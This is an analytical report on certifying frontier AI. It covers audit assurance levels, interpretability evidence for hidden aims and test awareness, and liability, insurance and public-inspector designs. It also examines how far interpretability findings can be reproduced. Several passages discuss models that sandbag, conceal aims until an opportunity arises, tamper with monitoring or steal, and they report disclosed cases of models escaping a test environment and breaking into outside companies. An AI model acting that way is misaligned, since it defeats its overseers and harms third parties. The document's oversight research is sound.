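| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions, with some internal information | Standard tests of one system revealed no glaring problem | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practice that departs from documents; concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
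| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to internals, records and staff | The company's tests hold up when repeated, and it followed its release rules for this deployment | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
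| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | The company kept to an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

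Auditors can complete an AAL-1 audit without seeing any activations. At AAL-2, they use model internals to investigate sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test). AAL-3 adds "comprehensive interpretability research", but the paper does not say what that research would have to find. The paper also lists unknown weaknesses in alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain at AAL-3. The levels mainly rank how hard it is for a company to fool its auditor, so an honest company could reach a high level without knowing that its model had a hidden aim.

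The paper gives three reasons why AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. First, auditors cannot be sure they have seen everything, and small omissions matter. For example, an employee could carry a model's weights out of a datacentre on a USB stick. Second, the information that would reassure outsiders is often what a company most needs to protect. Cryptographic methods could let a company prove facts about a model without revealing it, but they are still too slow to use at scale. Third, a company can change its systems almost instantly, so even a complete inspection soon goes out of date without continuous monitoring.

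In January 2026 the authors thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they called both dates uncertain. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) has since described a pilot of one way to give evaluators secure access, which addresses only part of the problem. The authors do not list interpretability among the priority areas in their research programme for reaching the higher levels, although they expect auditors will eventually need techniques that can rule out deception by "human or machine".

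### When a good record is not enough

Those who favour internal evidence can reply that licensing by track record suits surgeons because surgical failures are fairly common, limited in scale and hard to hide. Sengupta and colleagues expect behaviour alone to become less adequate evidence as models grow more capable.

Rare failures are hard to rule out even when nothing is hidden. If a system fails with probability p on each independent use, the chance of seeing no failure in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, that chance must fall to 5%, which takes about 3 ÷ p uses without a failure. For a rate of one in a million, that is about 3 million uses. A widely used chatbot could reach that number quickly, but only by exposing the public to the risk. If one failure would be catastrophic, being able to revoke a licence afterwards does little good.

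Concealment is worse because the uses are no longer a fair sample. If an agent steals only large sums, even 3 million small payments will not show that it steals.

Internal evidence does not automatically solve either problem. The fictional certificate for the payments agent used 1,000 scenarios per condition to rule out a 2-point rise in misconduct, and ruling out a rise of one in a million would again take millions of runs. Internal evidence has an advantage only when examiners can find the mechanism behind a failure without first triggering the failure. Even an unreliable search could then be useful. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 5% chance a model has a hidden aim, and that a search finds half of such aims and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.025 ÷ (0.025 + 0.95), or about 2.6%. A clean record would leave it at 5% if the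 model could behave well until it had an opportunity to pursue the aim. The benefit of the search disappears if it detects almost nothing.

Konrad and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct signal of deceptive aims, and call it necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. Their framework can also limit how a system is used, which does not require interpretability. A payments agent that cannot move more than $500 without human approval has far less opportunity to do what its designers fear. Where no adequate check on outputs exists, verifier strength scores 0 and the rule forbids autonomous use, though a named person may still use the system for advice. For the most dangerous uses, the rule could therefore lead to the same refusal an advocate of internal evidence would want. They do not explain how an assessor would establish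 that ordinary checks are inadequate against a model that conceals its aims.

The proposals are largely compatible because each can cover a different part of the work. Brundage and colleagues' proposal excludes companies that only deploy other firms' models, and they say that high-risk settings need separate assessments. They also say that an audit of a deployer is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model. Sengupta and colleagues describe interpretability as a complement to behavioural methods. A hospital could therefore rely on an audit of the developer, a certificate for a narrow claim about the model, and its own monitoring.

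Proposals differ on what to permit while methods for examining a model's internals are immature. A developer could pass an audit at AAL-1, the recommended minimum, and a deployment could meet all six of Konrad and colleagues' conditions, without anyone having looked inside the models. Sengupta and colleagues call internal transparency a basic requirement. Enforcing that today would exclude most leading models, even from uses where people can easily check the output and a mistake does little harm. The requirement is easier to defend for an autonomous system whose first serious failure could be irreversible.

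## Who should run the certifiers: licensed firms, insurers or the state

Researchers have proposed three ways to issue these certificates. A government could license private firms to check AI developers, require developers to carry insurance and leave the checking to insurers, or send its own inspectors.

The fictional certificate for the email-and-payments agent shows how the designs differ. In it, the certifier attested that suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested raised its rate of misconduct by less than 2 percentage points. Suppose the certificate is wrong because the certifier missed a second copy of that representation, and the agent later steals from the companies that use it and from their suppliers.

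| Design | Who sets the standard | Who picks and pays the certifier | Who loses if the certificate is wrong | What interpretability has to supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed firms | Government sets outcomes; firms devise the tests | The developer | Victims or the developer, depending on liability law; the certifier may lose its licence | A link to a measurable outcome |
| Insurers | Insurers, through policy terms; government sets the minimum cover | The developer, through its premium | The insurer, up to the limit of the policy | A change in the estimated risk |
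| Public inspectors | Government | Government picks; taxpayers or an industry levy could pay | Victims or the developer; the agency loses public trust | Grounds for an official decision |

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic make the academic case for licensed firms in *Regulatory Markets* (2026). They argue that governments face a technical deficit and a democratic deficit. The technical deficit is that legislators and agencies cannot turn goals such as fairness into technical requirements quickly enough. They therefore leave the details to industry standards bodies, whose committees consist mostly of engineers from the companies that will adopt the standards. This creates the democratic deficit, because these engineers make choices about values that voters should control.

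Under their proposal, a government sets the outcomes it wants. These can be metrics, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or principles, such as public confidence in road safety. Private regulators devise methods for achieving the outcomes, and the government licenses those whose methods work. Every company in the industry must then buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can write rules, monitor the company and fine it.

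Companies can switch between licensed regulators, so the regulators compete on cost and efficiency. In theory they cannot compete by lowering their standards, because the government audits their results and can suspend or revoke their licences. Hadfield and Clark hope this market will attract investment in new tools for checking AI, which they doubt the public sector could develop.

In a hypothetical example about biological weapons, a government sets a date by which developers of frontier models must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses. An expert group assesses applicants for the license against a general principle: their work should justify high confidence that a model will not help non-state groups make certain toxins. The group decides what counts as high confidence and revises its view as methods improve. More specific requirements or metrics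 come later.

The proposal first appeared in a December 2019 preprint, which discussed failures in credit rating and aircraft certification more fully. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, describes the April 2023 version as having the same division of labour between government and competing regulators. The 2026 version takes account of later developments in AI policy. At least its red-teaming example is new since the 2023 version, because it draws on a US executive order of October 2023.

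Licensing could also work across borders. One country might license a certifier that relies on interpretability, while another accepts only behavioural tests. A developer could hire a certifier that both countries recognise, without either government having to adopt the other's standards.

For the payments agent, a government might limit the number of unauthorised payments per million. The licensed certifier would choose the suppression experiment and the 2-point threshold to meet that limit. It would then have to show that models which pass the experiment later make fewer unauthorised payments. Nobody has shown this yet. If the agent often made such payments, they would appear in the government's data, and the certifier could lose its licence.

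Rare disasters provide much less information. Suppose, using invented figures, that each client of a careful certifier has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and each client of a lax certifier has a 2% chance. If each certifier has five clients, the chance of a clean record after three years is 86% (0.99¹⁵) for the careful one and 74% (0.98¹⁵) for the lax one. The government would probably see two clean records and be unable to tell which certifier to trust. It would have to judge their methods instead, as the expert group does in the biological weapons example. For interpretability, that means knowing how often a method finds hidden aims when they exist.

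Hadfield and Clark acknowledge other ways the market could fail. Two or three developers may be too few to sustain competing regulators. Regulators might collude with each other, or help their clients cheat. Governments might neglect oversight, or take back control after a highly publicised accident. They argue that supervising five or ten regulators could be easier than supervising 1,000 companies, but this advantage disappears at the frontier, where there are few companies to supervise.

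### Voluntary certificates and liability protection

Fathom, a nonprofit, promotes a related design built on independent verification organisations (IVOs). In its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a state sets the desired outcomes with public input and authorises IVOs. The IVOs write technical criteria and check the models of developers that volunteer. Models that pass receive a seal, which they lose if they later fall short. IVOs lose their licences if they fail to stay independent of industry.

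A state can encourage developers to volunteer for certification by offering tort protection, which makes a certified developer harder to sue when its model causes harm. Suppose the agent in the payments case steals $3 million from suppliers who never agreed to deal with it. The suppliers could normally sue the developer, but if the developer had complete protection, they would have to bear the loss themselves, even though the certificate was wrong.

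Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that such protection also weakens the developer's incentives. In his view, a developer facing liability has reason to reduce risk by any cost-effective means, but a protected developer has reason to do only what earns the protection. The developer of the payments agent might spend its money on passing the suppression experiment when a $500 limit on unapproved payments would prevent more theft. A certificate about one mechanism is therefore a poor basis for broad legal protection.

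Fathom no longer wants all verification to be voluntary. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* supports mandatory verification for catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control, and voluntary verification for harms to people and property. Fathom also concedes that a competitive marketplace fits the voluntary tier more naturally. Competition is supposed to improve certifiers' methods, but it may be weakest in the catastrophic tier, where people worry most about hidden aims.

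The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, would create a mandatory tier of this kind. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as referred to two committees on 23 July. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would each have to hire a licensed IVO of their choice. According to King, every six months the IVO would send its assessment to the developer and the government at the same time, which would make it harder for the developer to hide an unwelcome report.

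Under the standard described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, IVOs would judge whether a developer has reduced risk enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of certain kinds. The standard has no numerical pass mark. An interpretability finding could inform an IVO's view of the risk, but the IVO would still have to weigh that risk against the benefits, and the summary gives no method for doing so.

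The IVO's own liability also matters. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports that the bill's June discussion draft included a liability shield for IVOs. The sponsors' summary of the later bill does not mention one. With such a shield, an IVO that approved a dangerous model might lose its licence and its reputation but would not have to compensate the victims.

### Freedman and Scholl on competition

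Freedman's case for IVOs starts with the weakness of the present system. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) cites two disclosures from July 2026. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. Freedman and Hadfield say the public knows of these failures only because the developers chose to reveal them. Anthropic had not detected its incidents when they happened. The claim is clearer for Anthropic than for OpenAI, because Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity itself.

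Freedman and Hadfield also want more expertise outside AI developers. A legal requirement to hire IVOs would create steady demand for engineers, security researchers and auditors who do not work for an AI company. In a Fathom statement on the bill, Freedman says competing verifiers would be accountable for real-world outcomes.

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, expects competition to have the opposite effect. His article *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* replies to an earlier one in which Freedman argued that IVOs could separate technical facts from political choices. Scholl thinks IVOs would do the minimum the government required and compete for clients on speed and cost. He compares them to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when an issuer could take its business to a more lenient agency.

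Buyers might not correct this. Someone buying a building wants strict fire codes because a fire would destroy their own property. A company buying an AI agent may prefer a lightly checked product with more features if other people would suffer most of the harm. In the payments case, customers would care about theft from their own accounts, but perhaps less about theft from their suppliers.

King supports the bill and argues that no developer would want an IVO that was slow, incompetent or more expensive, which would push IVOs towards excellence. This inadvertently illustrates Scholl's point, because Scholl expects speed and low cost to crowd out safety. King answers that the government could revoke the licence of an IVO that did biased or shoddy work.

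The dispute therefore depends on whether the government can recognise shoddy work. It probably can when failures are common and easy to count. But when a certifier looks for a hidden aim in a model, a quick search and a careful one may both find nothing, so a developer would have good reason to buy the quick one. Scholl's claim that competition will always favour speed and low cost is too strong, but his objection is most convincing for the kind of certificate that interpretability is supposed to support.

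Weil adds that a public body able to second-guess IVOs' technical judgements would need expertise and political independence. If the government had such a body, there would be much less reason to hire private verifiers.

One remedy is to assign IVOs to developers at random, so that a lenient IVO gains no extra clients. Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition that is meant to drive innovation. Random assignment would remove competition for developers' favour, but IVOs could still compete for a larger share of assignments if a government planted flaws in test models and gave more work to the IVOs that found them. The government would need its own experts to run such trials.

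### Insurers with money at stake

Weil would leave assessment to insurers, because an insurer that misjudges a risk either charges too little and loses money on claims or charges too much and loses clients. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, and insurers would set the premiums and safety conditions. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent.

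Weil draws on the history of Underwriters Laboratories, a product certifier that began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers. The insurers needed honest assessments of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay Underwriters Laboratories for its tests, but Weil thinks this works because the products' buyers are usually also the people at risk. Frontier AI can harm people who never bought it, so he does not expect customers to demand enough safety.

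In the payments case, the developer would choose an insurer and pay the premium. The insurer might hire a certification body to run the suppression experiment, but that body would be working for a client that wanted an accurate result. When the agent stole from suppliers, the suppliers could sue the developer, and the insurer would pay up to the policy's limit. The insurer would also have reason to monitor the agent throughout the policy, because its money would remain at risk.

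An insurer would need to convert the certificate into an expected loss. Weil suggests that premiums could depend on a model's training compute, its evaluations and how widely the developer deploys it, with a surcharge for systems that are hard to assess. He does not mention interpretability. The value of interpretability evidence to an insurer would depend heavily on its detection rate.

If a hidden aim would lead to $200 million in insured claims during the policy year, and the chance of one is 5%, as in the earlier example, the expected loss is $10 million. A clean result from a search that finds half of such aims would lower the chance to about 2.6% and the expected loss to about $5.1 million, which could justify a discount of up to $4.9 million. If the search finds only one hidden aim in ten, a clean result would lower the expected loss only to about $9 million, which could justify a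 discount of up to about $1 million. An insurer that did not know the detection rate would have little reason to offer either discount.

Insurers can cover risks even when losses are rare. Weil notes that they covered satellite launches before there was any history of satellite losses, and that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created pools to insure nuclear reactors that had never melted down. Insurers need only a price at which they are willing to offer cover, and they can set it high when evidence is scarce. Policies usually last a year, and a major change such as a new frontier training run would trigger a new assessment.

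Correlated losses are harder, because thousands of customers may use copies of the same model. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million, so the expected total is $10 million. If their losses are independent, the actual total will usually be close to that, and an insurer with $100 million could pay it. If the losses all depend on one flaw, there is a 1% chance that everyone loses at once and the total is $1 billion. The same insurer would go bankrupt after paying $100 million, so its own expected loss is only $1 million. It could charge a tenth of the proper price and still expect to break even.

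Weil accepts that this problem is unavoidable for the largest disasters. He notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, more than any private insurer could cover. For extreme risks, he writes, an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He therefore limits his main claim to an "insurable layer" of harms that private capital can cover. For larger harms, he proposes making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, with the government covering some losses beyond that. Courts could also award punitive damages after near misses. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones, and would keep public oversight of risks that premiums do not reflect.

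Weil also argues that many precautions against insurable losses, such as better security and containment, would reduce the chance of a catastrophe. That seems right for those precautions, but it may not apply to searches for a model's hidden aims. A model that behaved well until it had a chance to do enormous damage would lead to few ordinary claims. Its insurer might never recover the cost of a careful search, because the search would mostly prevent losses above the policy's limit. The public body overseeing those losses would then need the technical expertise that Weil's design was meant to let the government do without.

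Supporters of IVOs and supporters of insurance also disagree about which should come first. Freedman and Hadfield say insurers have no trusted third-party basis for judging catastrophic risk, so an insurance market could emerge only after independent verification is in place. Weil thinks mandatory insurance would create demand for accurate verification. The two could develop together, and Weil says an amendment to the FRONTIER Act could connect them.

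### Public inspectors

The case for public inspectors is that some checks are too important, or require too much secret information, to leave to a firm the developer chooses. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues reached this view in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024) by comparing nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States. The regimes covered aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities and large online platforms, as well as cybersecurity for nuclear plants, the power grid and government contractors.

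Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe or uncertain, safety claims were costly to verify and the information was sensitive. They were also more involved where a few firms dominated the industry. In nuclear cybersecurity, for instance, public bodies help collect the evidence and make the final judgement. There are too many radio devices for that, and they usually do less harm, so private parties do most of the auditing.

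Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a procedure for deciding who should conduct an audit:

1. Decide whether the audit is critical, based on the risk, its uncertainty, the cost of verification and the sensitivity of the information.
2. Consider who has, or could efficiently build, the necessary staff, skills and access, given the number of audits.
3. Choose the type of auditor that best fits those needs.

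For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in critical-risk evaluations that need access to a model's internals. They would leave most governance and security audits, and standard tests of inputs and outputs, to private firms under public supervision. Because there are few leading developers, even a fairly slow public body might be able to examine them all.

The comparison supports public inspection mainly by showing that governments already take this role in comparable industries. It does not show that public auditing works better, because Stein and colleagues describe who does the auditing in each industry but do not measure how well it works. They assume that a regime is likely to be effective if its auditors' characteristics suit the industry's conditions. Some of their measures are also crude, such as using the number of Google News results to represent public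 concern.

Under this design, a government agency would write the claim about the payments agent and run the suppression experiment itself, or appoint outside experts to do so. The developer could not look for a more lenient examiner. If the certificate was wrong, officials would face public criticism, but their agency would not necessarily have to compensate anyone. Officials could also be too close to the industry. Hadfield and Clark list lobbying, shared professional networks and reliance on companies' information among the ways industries already influence public regulators.

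Recruitment is another obstacle. Stein and colleagues estimate that auditing advanced AI in a jurisdiction the size of the United States might require hundreds of public employees, many with technical skills. A single threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors. They call the estimate rough and base it on a US industry worth $25 billion in 2024, so growth since then would probably raise it. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments can recruit top engineers or give them enough incentive to innovate, although their design also requires governments to employ experts to supervise private regulators.

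Public inspectors also need evidence that can justify an official decision, and how much they need depends on who has the burden of proof. If the payments agent had committed misconduct in 20 cases under suppression instead of 18, it would have narrowly missed its certificate. But an agency that had to prove suppression increased misconduct could not have done so with that result, because the 95% interval for the increase, about −0.1 to 2.1 points, includes zero.

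Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have to justify the order if the developer requested a hearing. An IVO that found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours. Ambiguous interpretability evidence might therefore be enough to withhold a certificate but not to suspend a model already in use.

The payments agent might not count as critical under Stein and colleagues' procedure, since any thefts it is likely to commit would be far from catastrophic. But they would still let a developer choose its own auditor only when the risks are well understood and the test is standardised. Nobody has yet standardised interpretability tests for hidden aims or awareness of being tested, so their reasoning supports having the government appoint the examiner, even one from a private firm.

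## Whether two examiners would reach the same finding

People who rely on a certificate need to know whether another competent examiner would have reached the same verdict. "Reproducible" can mean three things here. In a rerun, someone runs the original code on the same model and gets the same numbers. In a repeat, a second team applies the same method with its own code and choices. In a cross-check, a different method leads to the same conclusion.

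Even the easier kinds of replication can fail. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which used an AI agent to check interpretability research, found that code often would not run because of missing packages or mismatches in how it handled a model's internals. In one case, a research agent had found a circuit for predicting acronyms that scored 0.66. The checking agent found an overlapping circuit that scored 0.72 in all three evaluation runs. If a certifier had set the pass mark at 0.70, the two agents would have reached opposite verdicts.

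A certificate requires at least that a second team repeat the examination and reach the same verdict, though it need not draw the same diagram of the network. If the claim is that a model contains a particular mechanism, the certifier also needs a cross-check by a different method, because two teams using the same faulty method will agree with each other. Certifiers could copy the format of *Mechanist* (2026), which gave AI systems the claims of 16 recent interpretability papers, without the papers or their code, and had each system design its own experiments. It graded the systems on how well they did this, so a high grade would not by itself confirm a claim.

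### Two correct accounts of one network

Two examiners can also disagree when neither has made a mistake, because more than one explanation of a network may pass the tests. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes.

Take XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. A network can compute it with three neurons:

- Neuron A is 1 if the first input is on and the second is off.
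- Neuron B is 1 if the second input is on.
- Neuron C is 1 if both inputs are on.

Otherwise each neuron is 0. The output is A + B − C, and the network answers "true" if this is above 0.5.

| First input | Second input | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| off | on | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| on | on | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One examiner concludes that the network computes "at least one is on, but not both". She locates "at least one" in neurons A and B together, and "both" in C. Her colleague concludes that it computes "only the first is on, or only the second is". He locates "only the first" in A and "only the second" in B minus C.

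Each examiner tests their own account with interchange interventions, which copy activations from one run into another. Suppose both inputs are on in the base run, and only the first is on in the source run. The first examiner copies C, which changes from 1 to 0. The output becomes 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, or "true", which is what her formula predicts once "both" is false. The second examiner copies A instead, which changes from 0 to 1. The output becomes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which his formula also predicts. Each account passes for all 16 ways of pairing a base with a source, so both examiners report 100% accuracy.

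Yet the two examiners disagree about what neuron B is for. If a developer claimed that a separate part of the network detects when both inputs are on, the first examiner would certify the claim and the second would not.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how often this happens. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then tried every possible circuit within it. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, 536 different sets of logic gates were consistent with each circuit's activations, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. They also took two of the 56 XOR formulas they had listed and searched for places in the network that could implement them. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some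 for each formula.

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one circuit explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement.

These totals include the same formula in different places, which is a less serious conflict than two different formulas. The networks are also tiny. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, but going beyond four gates did not noticeably reduce it further. A language model has to fit many tasks into its neurons, so it might have less room for rival explanations, but nobody has shown this. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers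 alone. In a milder example from GPT-2 Small, Asiaee's set of 13 attention heads and his set of three both passed the same 90% test.

### When the mapping does the work

Both examiners could find their variables in the three-neuron network by addition. In a trained language model, an examiner usually has to search for a mapping, which is a transformation of the activations that separates one variable from another. Most researchers allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, but the theory of causal abstraction does not require mappings to be linear.

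In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without a limit of this kind the theory becomes trivial. Under their assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is a perfect abstraction of any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for any output, each layer has some setting that produces it. A flexible enough mapping can then recover the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer after a swap, and select activations that produce this answer, so the network gets a perfect score even though the mapping did the computation.

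The proof covers only networks that solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues also ran experiments on networks that do not. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and sentences in which one person gives something to another. The proposed algorithm identifies the recipient from the order of the names. With a powerful non-linear mapping, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, even though untrained models have random weights and cannot do the task. Linear mappings came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

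The choice of mapping also affected where the variables seemed to be. In a small network trained on a puzzle about matching pairs, linear mappings worked much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, while non-linear mappings worked almost perfectly in every layer. An examiner using linear mappings would therefore report that the variables fade in the third layer, but an examiner using non-linear mappings would not.

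One further test did expose the false match. The non-linear mapping failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared during training. A certifier can run this check with little effort, but it has to decide in advance what counts as new. A mapping for test awareness might work on new wordings of familiar scenarios and still fail on a new kind of scenario.

### Features that appear in only one run

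Two examiners who each train a sparse autoencoder on the same model can also find different features, because training starts from random numbers.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in this random start. They paired each feature from one run with a feature from another and measured the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Each feature has one direction that determines when it activates and another that determines what it adds to the reconstructed activations. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared only if both directions matched it to the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7.

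By this standard, two runs on the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two runs on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others. Some of these unshared features had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the most similar feature in the other run responded to stray characters inside longer words.

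Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report a consistency of 0.80 for the same small model. This figure and the 42% can both be correct, because 0.80 is the average similarity of all the matched pairs, while 42% is the share of features that passed a threshold. If half of the pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the other half 0.65, the average would be 0.80, but only half would count as shared.

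The different measures probably do not explain the whole gap. In Song and colleagues' data, 13,640 of 16,383 pairs (83%) had a similarity above 0.58. That threshold is lower than 0.7, and they compared only one direction per feature, but 83% is still far above 42%. Song and colleagues also studied a different part of the model, chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, and used half as many features. Paulo and Belrose found that smaller autoencoders overlap more.

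The two groups also disagree about design. Song and colleagues got their best results from TopK autoencoders, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, but Paulo and Belrose found TopK less stable than an older design. A certifier therefore cannot rely on a supposedly stable design, and would have to train several autoencoders on the model it is assessing and report how well they agree.

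Rare features are the least stable. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the average similarity was 0.96 for the most frequently active features and 0.51 for the rarest. A feature connected with occasional misconduct might well be rare, so an examiner who searched one autoencoder and found nothing would have learned little.

Training more autoencoders would not resolve every ambiguity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, training an autoencoder to reconstruct activations cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. If every test prompt in the data also looks artificial, one examiner might label the resulting feature "being tested" and another "artificial text", and the data would not show which label was right.

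A certifier could publish one autoencoder and require everyone to use it. Two teams would then reach the same finding more often, but partly because they shared the chance results of a single training run. Paulo and Belrose suspect that something similar happened in a study that matched features across layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, because they learned that Google DeepMind had used the same random seed for every autoencoder in the collection.

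### What the MIB benchmark tests

Choosing a method would be easier if researchers knew which ones worked best. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on fixed sets of inputs and interventions. The tasks include working out who receives an object, two-digit arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B. Anyone can submit a method to be scored on a private test set.

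One half of the benchmark concerns circuits. A method ranks the connections in a model by importance. The evaluators keep the top 0.1%, then the top 0.2%, and so on, and replace what the remaining connections carry with values from a different input. At each size they measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives:

faithfulness = (circuit's preference − preference with everything replaced) ÷ (full model's preference − preference with everything replaced)

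A value of 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the full model does. The main score is the average distance from 1 across all sizes, so 0 is best. Circuits chosen at random scored between 0.68 and 0.75. The best method overall, EAP-IG-inputs, scored between 0.00 and 0.22. It uses gradients to estimate how much the answer would change if each connection carried its replacement value. Several similar methods scored nearly as well.

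Mueller and colleagues also trained one network to contain a known circuit, to check whether methods found the right connections. EAP-IG-inputs had an AUROC of 0.71, and a closely related method scored highest, at 0.81. Random rankings scored 0.44. Another method, which measures the effect of each connection exactly but one at a time, scored only 0.28, although it had come within 0.02 of perfect faithfulness on GPT-2 Small. It may have scored lower because it used fewer examples. Still, a certifier should not assume that a method that finds faithful circuits in one network will find the true circuit in another.

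The other half tests whether methods can locate a particular variable, such as the position of the right answer in a list of choices. The score is the percentage of swaps that give the predicted output. These are averages across the layers of Gemma 2 2B:

| Method | Position of the right answer | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 77% | 75% |
| Selected neurons | 63% | 66% |
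| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 51% | 64% |
| All activations at that point | 44% | 48% |

Distributed alignment search trains a linear mapping to fit the proposed algorithm, which gives it an advantage over methods that must choose from ready-made features. On the MIB benchmark, sparse-autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons. MIB does not rank autoencoders against circuit methods, because the benchmark's two halves score different things.

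No method worked well for the "carry the one" step in addition. On Gemma 2 the search scored 31%, no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues could not tell whether the models lack such a variable or represent it non-linearly. A certifier who looked for a dangerous mechanism and failed to find it would likewise be unable to tell whether the model lacked it or represented it in a way the search missed.

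A later competition on MIB helped with a narrower problem. According to Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, one team noticed that a connection could appear to help the model in one sample of data and hinder it in another. The team drew repeated samples and dropped the connections whose effect kept changing sign. Combined with other changes, this method did about as well as EAP-IG-inputs on most tasks but much worse on one (0.45 against 0.14). Certifiers could use the same resampling to flag unstable connections, which a second team with different data might leave out.

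Another team got much better at locating variables by using non-linear mappings, but such mappings can fit even untrained networks. Benchmark scores could therefore lead researchers to favour the tools that most need controls.

### What a certifier can settle in advance

An obvious remedy for flexible mappings is to restrict them before the examination begins. Sutter and colleagues say that the problem they identified does not arise with linear mappings, and that using these may be sensible if there is reason to think the model encodes the relevant information linearly. There is some reason to think so, because *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model as of August 2025, although researchers had found such representations in small networks. This evidence is limited,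 since most searches have used linear mappings.

Restricting examiners to linear mappings is safer for claims that a mechanism is present than for claims that it is absent. If the mapping misses a mechanism the developer claimed was present, the developer loses a certificate it deserved, but missing one the developer claimed was absent can let a dangerous model pass. The restriction also doesn't make explanations unique, because both accounts of the three-neuron network used only addition and would be allowed.

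Certifying narrow predictions is a better answer to that problem. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation may not need to be unique if people only want to predict or control what a network does. The two examiners of the XOR network disagree about neuron B, but both would find that fixing neuron C at 0 makes the network answer "true" when both inputs are on. A certificate could state that result without endorsing either examiner's explanation.

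The fictional certificate for the payments agent takes this approach, but its prediction still depends on what the certifier suppresses. Two teams might suppress different directions in the activations, each time reducing the model's ability to recognise tests to about chance, and measure different rises in misconduct. Publishing one direction would make the result easy to repeat but could hide a larger rise from the other. The certifier should require the model to stay within the limit for every such direction that either team finds.

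Relying on narrow predictions also removes much of the appeal of internal evidence. An explanation known to be correct could support conclusions about untested inputs. A list of successful predictions gives much weaker support, because two explanations can make the same predictions for every tested input and different ones for the next. The examiners could try all four inputs to the XOR network, but nobody can try every input to a language model.

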